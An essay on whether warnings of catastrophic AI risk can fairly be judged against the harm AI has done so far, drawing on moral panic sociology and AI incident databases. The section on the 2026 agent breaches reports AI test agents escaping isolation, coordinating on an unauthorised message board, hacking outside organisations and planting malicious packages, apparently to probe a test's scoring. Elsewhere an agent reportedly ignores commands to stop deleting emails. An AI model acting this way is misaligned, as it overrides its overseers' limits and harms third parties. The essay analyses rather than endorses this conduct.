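# Can warnings of catastrophic AI risk be judged against the harm that has occurred?

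## What it means to call a warning out of proportion

Catastrophic AI risk is the possibility that artificial intelligence (AI) will cause harm on a very large scale, either because people misuse it or because systems act outside human control. The threshold for a catastrophe depends on the definition. Some laws on frontier AI, the most capable models of their day, set it at about 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Existential risk, which is the risk of human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's prospects, covers a small part of the harms above that threshold.

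People have warned of catastrophic AI outcomes for years, and critics often reply that AI has not done enough harm so far to justify the alarm. This reply judges the warning by realised harm, which is damage that has already occurred and that investigators can attribute at least partly to AI. Anyone who calls an alarm excessive has some idea of how much alarm would have been right. For a familiar hazard such as road traffic, the yearly count of deaths gives a rough standard. Nobody has such a count for a hazard that has never occurred, so people disagree about what to use instead. An unusually public dispute about this began in September 2026.

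### The warnings of September 2026

On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Coxon had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a very large amount of data. Coxon accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence", meaning AI that outperforms even the ablest people. He wrote that the people developing the technology sincerely think it "could kill us all" before the decade ends. He called the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure of the race, without calling it fake, and thought that private companies should not make such a decision alone.

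A day later, Evan Hubinger publicly agreed with him. Hubinger leads alignment science at Anthropic, which studies how to make AI systems act as people intend. In *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*, CBS News quoted his personal estimate that the chance of AI killing everyone is ">10% within the next decade". He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence.

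Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to the Associated Press report that ran as Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). Senator Bernie Sanders said he would soon introduce legislation to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also issued a warning. ABC7's *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026) summarised it as saying that a swarm of AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little supervision) might take control of the internet within six months to a year if companies did not put more work into safeguards.

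Within weeks, critics were calling the warnings a panic. Lind's *‘AI extinction’ is the new Covid panic* (2026) used the word in its title, and the Los Angeles Times' *No, AI bots won’t extinguish humanity on their own* (2026) described a "full-blown panic". In September, the science writer Philip Ball wrote in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (2026) that Hubinger's number seemed "plucked out of thin air". In October, in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, he referred to "the current panic" and observed that the claims were not new and that the press had hardly asked where they came from. By then he objected mainly to the framing, arguing that the AI industry had set the terms of the debate and taught the public to defer to it.

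Some sceptics suspect that people talk of extinction to make a product look powerful. Coxon denied this, and Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* reported that he left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares would have vested. Ball accepts that both men meant what they wrote. Their sincerity answers the marketing charge against them, but sincere people can still be badly wrong about the size of a danger.

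### The parts of a warning

A warning of this kind has four parts: the probability of the harm, its severity, the period in which it might occur, and the condition it depends on. People who warn in public seldom give all four.

| Who warned | Probability | Severity | Time window | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coxon | No figure ("could") | Death of everyone | By the end of the decade | The race to self-improving superintelligence goes on |
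| Hubinger | More than 10 per cent | Death of everyone | Within ten years | Future systems far exceed today's, and alignment remains unsolved |
| Amodei | No figure ("might") | AI agents take over the internet | Six months to a year | Companies do not devote more time to safeguards |

The severity column shows that these warnings differ widely. Coxon and Hubinger meant extinction, which is far worse than the 50 deaths that some laws set as the minimum for a catastrophe. Amodei's scenario could pass the $1 billion threshold without killing anybody.

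The condition is the part that most easily drops out in retelling. Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* and Outlook India's *AI Could ‘Kill All Humans’?* both reported that Hubinger considers the risk from existing models low and that his worry concerns future ones. His figure therefore combines two judgements. Leaving aside extinction by lesser systems, the chance of the disaster equals the chance that somebody builds such systems within ten years, multiplied by the chance that they kill everyone if somebody does:

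P(extinction) = P(systems built) × P(extinction, given that they are built)

If the systems have a 50 per cent chance of being built, the total risk exceeds 10 per cent only if the chance that they prove fatal once built is above 20 per cent. If they have a 20 per cent chance of being built, the chance that they prove fatal must be above 50 per cent. A reader who puts the chance of their being built below 10 per cent must reject Hubinger's total, however hard they think the systems would be to control. Two people can therefore disagree about the total simply because they disagree about how fast the technology will advance.

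Several replies to Coxon each address a single part of the warning. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026), a critic of the AI industry, rejected the timing, extinction by 2030, but defended Coxon against attacks on his character. Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* disputed the probability, on the ground that nobody has a framework for assigning one. Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, similarly wrote that such forecasts are "better understood as prophecies", because each depends on untestable assumptions about how events would lead to extinction. He and his colleagues had earlier examined nuclear weapons, pathogens and deliberate manipulation of the climate as routes to extinction. According to the Los Angeles Times, they could not rule extinction out, but found that all three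 routes required human action and that anyone attempting one would face severe obstacles.

None of these objections depends on how much harm AI has done so far. The condition in Hubinger's warning also weakens any direct appeal to the record, because people who think today's models are fairly safe expect little harm today, whether they believe tomorrow's models may be lethal or will be safe as well. Vermeer's complaint is that this makes the warning harder to test. If every year with little harm fits the forecast, its author should name some other observation that would count against it.

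### Three comparisons under one word

A warning has to be out of proportion to something, and people in the debate switch between at least three comparisons without saying so. The first is between alarm and past harm. The second is between alarm and expected loss, which is the probability of a harm multiplied by its size, summed over the possible outcomes. The third is between the cost of a response and the loss it would avert.

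An invented case shows how they can differ. A town lies below a dam of an entirely new design, which has stood for five years without hurting anyone. An engineer estimates a 1 per cent chance that the dam will burst in the next ten years. A burst would kill 20,000 people. The residents worry about the dam roughly as much as they worry about traffic, which kills five of them a year. They want the council to empty the reservoir permanently, which would cost $3 billion.

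Whether the residents worry too much depends on the comparison one makes. They do if the test is past harm, because traffic has killed 25 people while the dam has stood and the dam has killed none. They worry too little if the test is expected loss, because a 1 per cent chance of 20,000 deaths over ten years amounts to 200 expected deaths, four times the 50 that traffic is likely to cause. The council also has to compare the costs of preventing those deaths. Emptying the reservoir would avert 200 expected deaths at $15 million each, while a $10 million siren that gave half the residents time to escape would avert 100 at $100,000 each. If the council normally pays up to $5 million to prevent a death, it should buy the siren and leave the reservoir full. On this comparison, the residents are right to be alarmed but wrong about the remedy.

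Two features of the example matter for AI. First, worry has no unit, so traffic had to serve as the yardstick, and a different yardstick would have led to a different verdict. Second, the engineer supplied a probability. Without that 1 per cent, the comparison with past harm is the only calculation anyone can still do, which probably explains much of its appeal in disputes where nobody trusts the forecasts.

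Both sides of the September dispute moved between the comparisons. In the thread reproduced in The Free Press Journal's *'It Could Kill Us All By The End Of The Decade'*, Coxon wrote that "no other human activity poses this level of danger", which is a claim about expected loss. He added that preventing a global race "may require costly actions such as a temporary ban on improving model capabilities". That proposal needs its own defence, because its merit depends on what a ban would cost and whether it would work. Someone could accept Hubinger's 10 per cent and oppose the ban because they expect rival countries to ignore it, or think the figure far too high and still want cheap precautions.

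In *There's Little Evidence for Today's AI Alarmism*, published in 2023 by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), an American think tank, David Moschella answered a one-sentence statement in which leading researchers had ranked extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. He wrote that the alarmists had "yet to provide compelling evidence" for their fears, and concluded that governments should be patient and deal with a small number of actual problems. That conclusion does not follow from a lack of evidence alone, because the expected loss would then be unknown and could be large or small. He also needed to assume that waiting would do little harm. He based that assumption on a forecast that the risks of AI would build up gradually, as those of climate change do, and that machines smarter than people were a very long way off. His case for patience is therefore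 only as good as his forecast, and he is predicting the future just as Hubinger is.

Ball's September article and the Los Angeles Times both argue that talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms. Ball's article lists fraud, child sexual abuse material, breach of copyright and political deepfakes as the dangers that need urgent legislation, and the Los Angeles Times names job losses and the environmental damage from data centres. Their claim is about how the public and legislators divide their attention, so its truth doesn't depend on whether Hubinger's estimate is right.

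### How sociologists test for disproportion

Sociologists have argued about disproportion for half a century in their work on moral panics, episodes of public alarm that exceed the threat that set them off. Stanley Cohen launched the idea in 1972 with *Folk Devils and Moral Panics*, a book about the British reaction to clashes between two youth groups, the mods and the rockers. Cohen called the person or group the public blames a folk devil.

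In 1994 Erich Goode and Nachman Ben-Yehuda gave the field its standard checklist, which Garland, in *On the Concept of Moral Panic*, sets out as five criteria:

- concern: some conduct or event causes anxiety
- hostility: the public treats the supposed culprits as folk devils
- consensus: the negative reaction is broad and unified
- disproportionality: people exaggerate the extent of the conduct or the threat it poses
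- volatility: the alarm appears suddenly and may fade as fast

The episode of September 2026 fits this list unevenly. There was plenty of concern and some hostility, though Coxon directed his at two of the richest companies in the industry, which are unusual folk devils. There was no consensus, since rebuttals appeared within days of the warnings. The alarm came suddenly, but one month is too short to tell whether it will fade. None of this shows whether the alarm was mistaken. According to the history blog Points, concern, consensus and volatility turn up in any good study of collective behaviour, and there is no moral panic without disproportion. The charge of moral panic therefore depends on disproportion, which is the hardest criterion to apply.

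Goode (2008), in *Moral panics and disproportionality*, defines disproportion as the gap between the threat or harm of a behaviour and the concern it generates. He tries to show that researchers can apply this definition by testing it on the American reaction to LSD in the 1960s. In 1966 the chair of a New Jersey drug commission called LSD "the greatest threat facing the country today" and more dangerous than the Vietnam War. In 1967 the journal *Science* published a weak study that seemed to show that LSD damages chromosomes, and the news spread across the country. A careful refutation in 1971 attracted far less attention. Alcohol did proven and irreparable harm to unborn children but raised no comparable outrage.

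Goode drew his indicators of disproportion from cases like this. They include atrocity stories that prove false, rare bad outcomes that reporters present as typical, and reporters and legislators who never check whether the terrible things are happening. He also looks for bills that suspend constitutional guarantees, activists who attach their own causes to the scare, and words such as "epidemic", "terrifying" and "unprecedented". He treats each indicator as a clue rather than proof. They all rest on a comparison between hazards, by which a society is panicking over one activity if it worries far less about others that do as much harm or more.

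Coxon's sentence about "no other human activity" sounds much like the New Jersey official's, but Goode's method can test only the official's claim. A sceptic in 1966 could have asked how many LSD users had been harmed and compared the number with the casualties in Vietnam. A sceptic can't make the same comparison for Coxon's warning, because it is about systems that nobody has built.

The clues are still useful for judging statements about the present. When an OpenAI model broke into the computers of another company, Hugging Face, during a test in July 2026, many reports described it as "going rogue". Ball cites the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who pointed out that safeguards had been off and that the engineers had inadvertently left the model a route to the internet. Anybody can check which account is closer to the facts, and a press that consistently preferred the more frightening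 one would be showing one of Goode's signals. An estimate for the next decade cannot be checked in this way. His list of tell-tale words has a similar limit, since "unprecedented" may be a symptom of hysteria or a plain description of a hazard without precedent.

### Waddington's objection and the replies

The best-known attack on the idea of disproportion came from a dispute about street robbery. In *Policing the Crisis*, Stuart Hall and colleagues (1978) asked why British society reacted so fiercely to "mugging" in the early 1970s, and called the reaction a moral panic. They based part of their case on statistics for the nearest legal category, assault with intent to rob. Sociology Twynham's *Stuart Hall policing the crisis* (2014), a teaching page, reports that these offences rose by an average of 33.4 per cent a year from 1955 to 1965, but by an average of only 14 per cent a year from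 1965 to 1972. The crime was growing more slowly when the panic broke out than it had before, so its growth could not explain the panic. Hall looked for the explanation in the economic troubles of British capitalism.

P. A. J. Waddington (1986), in *Mugging as a moral panic*, replied that this reasoning confused rates of change with increments of change. If there had been 100 offences in 1955, Hall's growth rate of 33.4 per cent a year would have produced roughly 1,800 in 1965, an average increase of about 170 each year. His later rate of 14 per cent a year would then have produced roughly 4,500 in 1972, an average increase of about 380 each year. The yearly increase would have more than doubled even though the growth rate fell by more than half. People experience offences rather than growth rates, so on this reading the public had more reason for alarm in 1972 than in 1965.

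Waddington's other objection is more fundamental. Hall and his colleagues contrasted the panic with what a "sober, realistic appraisal" would support, but they never said how to recognise one. Waddington argued that without criteria of proportionality, nobody can distinguish a sober appraisal from a panic, and he used racial attacks as his example. An analyst without a stated criterion can call the alarm about one crime a panic and the alarm about another a fair response, and nobody can show that either verdict is wrong.

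The mugging dispute matters for AI because both sides had data on harm that had already occurred, yet disagreed about whether the reaction was excessive. The police had counted the harm for decades, and both sides argued from official statistics. But a count of harm does not by itself determine how much alarm the harm deserves. Someone who judges warnings about AI by the harm it has caused so far would therefore face Waddington's question even if the record of that harm were complete.

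Goode answers that the critics contradict themselves. He is responding mainly to two later sociologists, Cornwell and Linders, who wrote in 2002 that the difficulties of measuring disproportion made it "virtually useless" as a guide, but who also held that the reaction to LSD had been proportional to the threat. Goode replies that if nobody can measure the reaction against the threat, nobody can call it proportional either. This objection is fair against Cornwell and Linders but weaker against Waddington, because it shows that the critics need a criterion too but does not supply one.

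Comparing hazards works better, because Goode does not have to know how much concern LSD deserved in absolute terms. He only has to show that alcohol did as much harm and drew less concern. But this inconsistency could mean that Americans worried too much about LSD or too little about alcohol, and Goode himself notes that they later began to take drunk driving and alcoholism more seriously. The method also requires a measure of the harm from each hazard. *Grounding and Defending the Sociology of Moral Panic* argues, much as Goode does, that sociologists can study a condition together with the claims people make about it, and so can test empirically whether the claims exaggerate. In *Morální panika a její kritici*, a review of critics of the moral panic concept, Slačálek disagrees, arguing that science cannot judge whether concern is proportionate and that the field needs to rethink the criterion.

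In 2001 Sheldon Ungar distinguished moral panics from public anxiety about risks. He argued that in a moral panic, powerful groups define the problem from above, and analysts can measure the alarm against experts' claims. Anxiety about risks more often grows from below, and the claims on each side are contradictory, ambiguous and impossible to resolve. When nobody can establish the size of a threat, analysts cannot judge in the same way whether people have exaggerated it.

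The AI warnings fit both sides of Ungar's division. Their origin makes them look more like a moral panic, since they come from researchers and executives at the leading companies, and Ball describes the extinction story as one that the industry itself imposed. But the state of the evidence makes them look like a risk. Hubinger puts the chance of extinction above 10 per cent, and Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on AI, called that figure "not unreasonable". Vermeer calls such figures prophecy. The Associated Press asked how reasonable the fears are and answered, "No one knows." The charge of disproportion depends on the state of the evidence, so Ungar's argument applies to the AI warnings.

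If critics cannot show that the alarm is too great, Coxon cannot show that it is too small either, and his claim that no other human activity is as dangerous is as unsupported as their charge of panic. Governments and companies still have to choose a level of response, even if they choose to do nothing. To defend that choice, they need a proportional baseline, which is a standard, set in advance, for how much alarm or response a hazard warrants. The sociologists who studied mugging could not agree on one despite having decades of police figures, and it is unclear what could serve as a baseline for a hazard with no precedent.

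## What the record of AI harm contains

The harm that AI has already done is the obvious candidate for a baseline. Several organisations keep public lists of it, and anyone comparing the warnings with that harm is likely to start from their figures. The two main totals differ by a factor of ten, largely because the organisations disagree about what to count.

### How the databases decide what to count

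The AI Incident Database (AIID) is a public archive of news reports and other documents about AI mishaps. Anyone can submit a report, and editors group the reports into numbered incidents. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as an alleged event in which an AI system played a part and people, property or the environment suffered harm or nearly did. Editors leave out an event if the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI. The AI doesn't have to be the main cause, and the harm doesn't have to be grave. An unjustified account suspension can qualify. The editors record what sources allege without ruling on whether it is true.

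A near miss also counts as an incident, called a "near harm", if something outside the system interrupted events that could readily have caused harm. If a robot moves dangerously until a worker cuts its power, the event is a near harm, but it usually isn't if the robot detects its own fault and shuts down, because the safeguard worked as designed. Editors use a separate category, "issues", for hazards that have not yet led to any event, and they normally exclude forecasts, thought experiments and errors that stay inside testing. Much of the evidence behind warnings about future AI is of these kinds, so it isn't counted as incidents.

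By the end of July 2026 the numbering had reached 1618. The news site Cybernews counted 346 cases for 2025, according to TechRound, and 179 of them were deepfakes (synthetic images, video or audio of real people).

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that gathers events from the news and labels them automatically. The list held about 17,048 incidents and hazards, with entries running to mid-September 2026. It includes more than the AIID does. The software labelled an anonymous, unverified account of people losing their jobs to AI as an incident because it described harm that had already happened. It also created a hazard entry from an article that discussed how people might misuse AI for espionage, disinformation and cyberattacks but reported no actual harm. AIID editors would normally file such an article as an issue or leave it out.

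Neither total measures how severe the harm was. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* uses large language models to sort the AIID's incidents and score each from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic) on ten types of harm. The *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot in which two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research independently graded the same ten incidents. Their agreement on severity was 0.31, conventionally called "fair", on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Ten incidents is a small sample, but the reviewers had read the same reports and followed the same instructions. Several of the models met the low standard of matching the reviewers' eventual consensus at least as well as the reviewers had matched each other.

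An older severity scheme on the AI Incident Database site, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, grades an event "severe" if a small number of people died or suffered grave injuries, or almost did. A count of severe incidents under this scheme therefore includes near misses as well as actual harm.

### What the entries describe

In *AI Incident Roundup*, Atherton (2026) sorted the 148 entries added to the AIID between May and July 2026 into groups. The table shows the groups most relevant to the warnings. Most of the cases are allegations or press reports that no court has tested.

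| Type of event | New entries | Cases among them | Harm or near miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbots linked to death, self-harm or violence | 11 | Alleged help in planning a mass shooting at Florida State University; the suicide of a Montreal web developer after conversations with ChatGPT | Mostly harm, with AI's part in dispute |
| Scams and impersonation | 27 | A cryptocurrency scam of nearly $1 million that used a deepfake of Canada's prime minister; scam networks with $75 million in proceeds that used a purportedly AI-powered platform | Mostly harm, with some failed attempts |
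| Sexual deepfakes | 12 | Hundreds of albums that a New Jersey man allegedly published | Harm |
| AI-assisted cyberattacks | Part of a group of 11 | Ransomware run by a language model, aimed at a company's live database | Harm and attempted harm |
| Unauthorised actions by agents | Part of the same 11 | An agent that reportedly tried to delete a Meta director's emails despite commands to stop | Harm and near misses |
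| Vehicles, robots and other physical systems | 18 | A driverless taxi that obstructed an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting in Austin | Harm and near misses |

Five of the eleven entries in the chatbot group involve deaths, though one of the five is about an AI-generated video rather than a chatbot. The two largest groups outside the table are political influence operations (25 entries) and false citations and similar errors in court filings, journalism and official documents (19).

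Most recorded incidents involve people using AI to deceive or exploit others. The MIT AI Risk Repository placed 426 incidents in its category for malicious actors, and 329 of these were fraud, scams or targeted manipulation. Only 2 per cent of all incidents occurred before the developer had released the system. The repository also found that systems for generating video, voices or images now account for around half of reported incidents, while the share caused by a system's lack of ability has been falling. A rise or fall in the number of deepfakes has little bearing on the uncontrolled systems that Coxon, Hubinger and Amodei warned about.

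### The agent breaches of 2026

The events closest to their warnings happened too late to be included in the table. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for download. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the company found on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried out the attack, and then took steps to contain them.

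OpenAI also brought in METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI systems, to investigate. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026), METR reported that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's scoring system worked, rather than to steal the answers.

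Anthropic announced on 30 July that three of its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests going back to April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, 2026). One model had published a malicious package in a public library of Python code, and the package ran on 15 systems. By September, according to The Nation's *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, Anthropic's total had risen to four and Meta had disclosed one breach of its own. OpenAI had acknowledged that its agents hacked a German wiki and RubyGems, a major repository of software code. Outside researchers said the agents had uploaded about 2,000 malicious packages to RubyGems and tried to steal credentials, while OpenAI called the agents' actions "benign". Security researchers alleged that the agents had more than two dozen other targets, which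 OpenAI had not confirmed.

Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* adds Google to the list of companies and reports damage to hundreds of corporate and government systems in the United States and Australia. These figures need not conflict, because they count different things. A company may disclose one episode in which its agents entered many systems. The AIID's rules allow a coordinated operation with common actors and a common aim to count as a single incident, so hundreds of breached systems could appear in the record as a handful of entries.

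Unauthorised access is realised harm, even when nobody is hurt. Some people also treat the Hugging Face breach as a near miss for something much larger. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, wrote that it felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover", and doubted that the next warning would be as clear, because later swarms could hide their tracks better. Melanie Mitchell's account of the engineers' mistakes makes it look more like a badly run test. Cotra and Mitchell agree on most of the facts but disagree about whether small incidents predict large ones, which counting incidents cannot settle.

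### The false intelligence report

In September 2026, CNN reported a near miss of another kind. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) described an intelligence report that circulated in the US military that spring, during the war with Iran. According to the intelligence report, a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme.

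An analyst in US Special Operations Command had given a chatbot classified intercepts mixed with public information, including details from the ship's manifest. The chatbot misidentified the cargo, and the analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report, according to The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot's false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war*. Officials discovered this only when they looked at the intelligence again, shortly before the operation was due to begin.

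The evidence for the story is uneven. Israel National News' *AI-generated false report nearly triggered US military action against Chinese ship* reports how many of CNN's sources supported each part. Four said the military had moved to intercept the ship, two said armed personnel were preparing to board, two said aircraft were already in the air, and only one said the report had "almost started a war". CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying or which chatbot the analyst had used, and the Pentagon did not respond to its questions. The New Republic's *U.S. Nearly Started Another War After Military Used AI to Write Report* called the possible war "World War III".

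If the sources are right, the episode probably meets the AIID's test for a near harm, since people outside the chatbot stopped the operation. But Atherton and McGregor allow an "AI system" to include human operators and an organisation's routines. If a final check of the intelligence was a normal part of the military's routine, an editor could argue that a safeguard had worked as designed and that there was no near harm to record.

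The episode adds nothing to a count of deaths. It would add one to a count of incidents, as does a delivery robot's crash into a Chicago bus shelter in March. Neither count reflects what might have happened if the boarding had gone ahead, and nobody knows how likely China would have been to respond with force.

### Whether any event has crossed the legal threshold

Severity grades are unreliable, but some frontier AI laws provide a cruder measure. They set the threshold for a catastrophe at 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Stephen Casper, a computer scientist and co-author of a Harvard study of AI-enabled terrorism, told the Harvard Gazette that his group used the same figures to define a major event, and that there had been no major biological or chemical incident so far.

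*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) sets a far higher threshold than the legal figure, reserving "catastrophic" for risks that affect roughly 10 per cent of the world's population, or more than 800 million people. No recorded harm comes close to that. Whether any harm has reached the legal figure is less clear, because of an attack on a school.

On 28 February 2026 a US strike hit a primary school in Minab, in south-eastern Iran. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* gives an estimate of 120 children killed, more than twice the number in the threshold. The US military was using AI to select targets on a large scale for the first time. Anthropic's Claude, as part of a military system called Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day of the war. The AIID lists the strike but describes an AI-enabled system only as "reportedly implicated".

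The dispute is about what the AI contributed. The United States had once classified the building as a naval facility. An analyst noticed in 2019 that the site had changed, but recorded this in a tool that wasn't linked to the official target database. Sources in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blame people for the mistake, and the article argues that more use of AI might have prevented it, since even an internet search could have revealed the school. Critics cited in the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* blame targeting errors across the whole campaign on too much reliance on AI.

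Under the but-for test, the strike does not count as AI harm if officers working by hand would have chosen the same building from the same outdated database, because the children would have died without any AI. It does count if the speed and length of the AI-generated lists led people to skip checks they would otherwise have made. The outdated record explains how the building could look like a target, but it does not establish which of these happened.

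A similar problem arises with an AIID entry reporting that Google's earthquake alert system for Android phones underestimated the 2023 Kahramanmaraş earthquake and failed to send urgent warnings to millions of people. The earthquake killed tens of thousands. Attributing 50 of those deaths to the software would require knowing how many people could have reached safety in the seconds a correct alert would have given them.

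The largest sum mentioned in Atherton's entry titles is the $75 million in scam proceeds, less than a tenth of the $1 billion financial threshold. Worldwide losses from AI-assisted fraud may well exceed $1 billion, but they come from many separate crimes, and Casper's group applies the threshold to a single event.

Therefore, no event that is agreed to have been caused by AI has crossed the legal threshold. The Minab strike has crossed it if AI contributed to the strike and a contributing role is enough.

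### Why the count makes a poor baseline

The errors in the count are large, and some make it too high while others make it too low. If they were small or ran in a known direction, a critic could reasonably accept these flaws and still prefer the count to a forecast.

Some harm never reaches a public list. Atherton and McGregor expect gaps where harm occurs inside private organisations, affects marginalised groups or goes unreported in English, and they warn that incidents may have occurred even where there are no records. The false intelligence report stayed out of the news for months. Sometimes even the user cannot say whether AI was involved. Airwars, which investigates civilian deaths in war, looked into a US airstrike in Iraq that killed a 20-year-old student, Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, in February 2024. A senior official said at the time that the strikes had used AI targeting, and the military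 later accepted that it had killed al-Rawi unintentionally. A spokesperson now says that the military has "no way of knowing" whether it used AI in particular strikes.

A count of harm also needs a measure of exposure, meaning how much people used the technology over the same period. Aviation measures exposure in passenger miles, and deaths per passenger mile have fallen 81-fold since 1970, according to the AI Incident Database. In *TIME*, Booth (2026) reported that AI incidents rose by 50 per cent a year from 2022 to 2024, to 2.25 times their 2022 level. If AI use tripled over those two years, incidents per use fell by a quarter, but if it only doubled, they rose by an eighth. Nobody can make this correction for the whole record, because no common unit covers a conversation with a chatbot, a mile in a driverless taxi and an hour of work by an agent.

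Causation is hard to establish in many cases besides Minab. A product with hundreds of millions of users will have some who would have taken their own lives without it, so a suicide after long conversations with a chatbot doesn't prove that the chatbot caused it, even though the messages may be shocking and the family may have good reason to blame it. To estimate how many deaths chatbots cause, researchers would have to compare users with similar people who don't use them, and also look for deaths that chatbots prevent. A list of cases provides neither the comparison nor the deaths prevented. Atherton and McGregor therefore tell readers that "implicated" does not mean solely responsible.

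Totals also rise when people look harder for incidents. Entry numbers in earlier roundups by Atherton (2025, 2026) imply 101, 108 and 109 new entries in the three quarters before May 2026. The next quarter added 148, but at least 15 of those concern Kosovo, where Atherton had noticed reports of manipulated media around an election and worked backwards through the local press. He warns against reading such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs. The 148 entries also include events from as far back as 2020, and Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) notes that the totals for past years keep changing.

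The OECD monitor depends on the news even more directly. Its maintainers observe that incidents seem to attract more media attention than before but have fallen as a share of all AI news. The software can also record an article about possible misuse as a hazard, so a wave of public warnings can raise the combined total of incidents and hazards without any new harm. A critic who checked the alarm of September 2026 against that total would be using a figure that partly counts coverage of the alarm.

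### Dividing alarm by harm

A ratio of alarm to harm illustrates these problems. One possible measure of alarm is the 100 million people Coxon's posts reached overnight. Dividing that number by various measures of harm gives the following results.

| What counts as harm | Number | People reached per item |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents and hazards in the OECD monitor | 17,048 | About 5,900 |
| AIID cases in 2025 | 346 | About 289,000 |
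| AIID entries on agents and cybersecurity, May to July 2026 | 11 | About 9.1 million |
| Events past the legal threshold, including Minab | 1 | 100 million |
| Events past the legal threshold, excluding Minab | 0 | No value |

The alarm is the same in every row, but it looks 49 times as excessive when the AIID's list replaces the OECD's, even though the world has not changed. The rows also cover different periods, and the idea of proportion does not determine whether to count the harm of a quarter, a year or a decade.

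Measuring alarm differently can reverse the conclusion. The Pew Research Center found that 37 per cent of American adults were more concerned than excited about AI in 2021 and 52 per cent were in 2026, according to The Nation. That share rose by about 40 per cent in five years, while reported incidents more than doubled between 2022 and 2024 alone. On these figures, public concern has grown more slowly than the harm, so a critic would have to conclude that Americans are not worried enough.

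None of the rows includes a correct value for comparison. To call 289,000 people per incident too many, a critic would need to say how many would have been right, which is the criterion Waddington found missing from the argument about mugging. The last row comes closest to what Coxon and Hubinger were warning about, but its ratio cannot be calculated because the divisor is zero. A critic who cites that zero is arguing that a disaster that has not yet happened is unlikely to happen, rather than measuring alarm against harm.

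## What years without a catastrophe can show

Critics who point to the absence of a disaster are right in principle. If a danger is large, harm should occur sooner or later, so each year without it should lower estimates of the danger, by an amount that depends on what the warning predicted for those years.

### The argument from absence

*Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025) makes a more careful argument than one that only counts years. It divides the case for existential risk into three links, and El Louadi looked for each in the record of 2023 to 2025 and found no instance of any. The first link is an intelligence explosion, a runaway process that I. J. Good suggested in 1965 would start with a machine able to design a better machine. The second is the superintelligence that would result. The third is lethal misalignment, in which that superintelligence pursues goals that destroy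 humanity. The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed the idea in his book *Superintelligence* (2014).

El Louadi's most detailed evidence is against an intelligence explosion. Experiments in self-improvement produced modest gains for one or two cycles and then levelled off. Human researchers came up with every major advance in model design. Performance rose smoothly as developers added computing power. Annual spending on research and development grew from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion, while the yearly gain on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025. El Louadi reasons that each gain should have become cheaper if models were improving themselves. He concludes that people should lower their estimate of the chance of a catastrophe in the near term.

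Looking for the steps that would lead to a catastrophe is better than counting disasters, because the early steps should appear before any disaster does. Their absence is stronger evidence that the risk is low than the absence of a disaster so far.

Some of the evidence is weaker than it looks. MMLU scores cannot exceed 100 per cent, so gains have to shrink as models approach that limit. El Louadi calculated his smooth curve from the growth in computing power and a published scaling law instead of plotting benchmark results. That curve would stay smooth even if models had begun to speed up their own development. He cites no source for his claim that rates of catastrophic failure have fallen by orders of magnitude.

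Later events have cast doubt on two of his findings. He reported no autonomous agency, but OpenAI's agents organised themselves for the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. Whether this amounts to "strategic awareness" depends on how the term is defined.

The finding that models do not improve themselves is also less secure, though the finding on lethal misalignment still stands. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. In an outside test, described in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents two unpublished research questions. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both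 results. So AI now does more of the work of improving AI, but nobody has shown the runaway process that Good described.

El Louadi acknowledges that data up to 2025 cannot rule out a later acceleration. Anyone who repeats his argument now has to include the 2026 record, which supports it less than the earlier data does.

### What zero events can rule out

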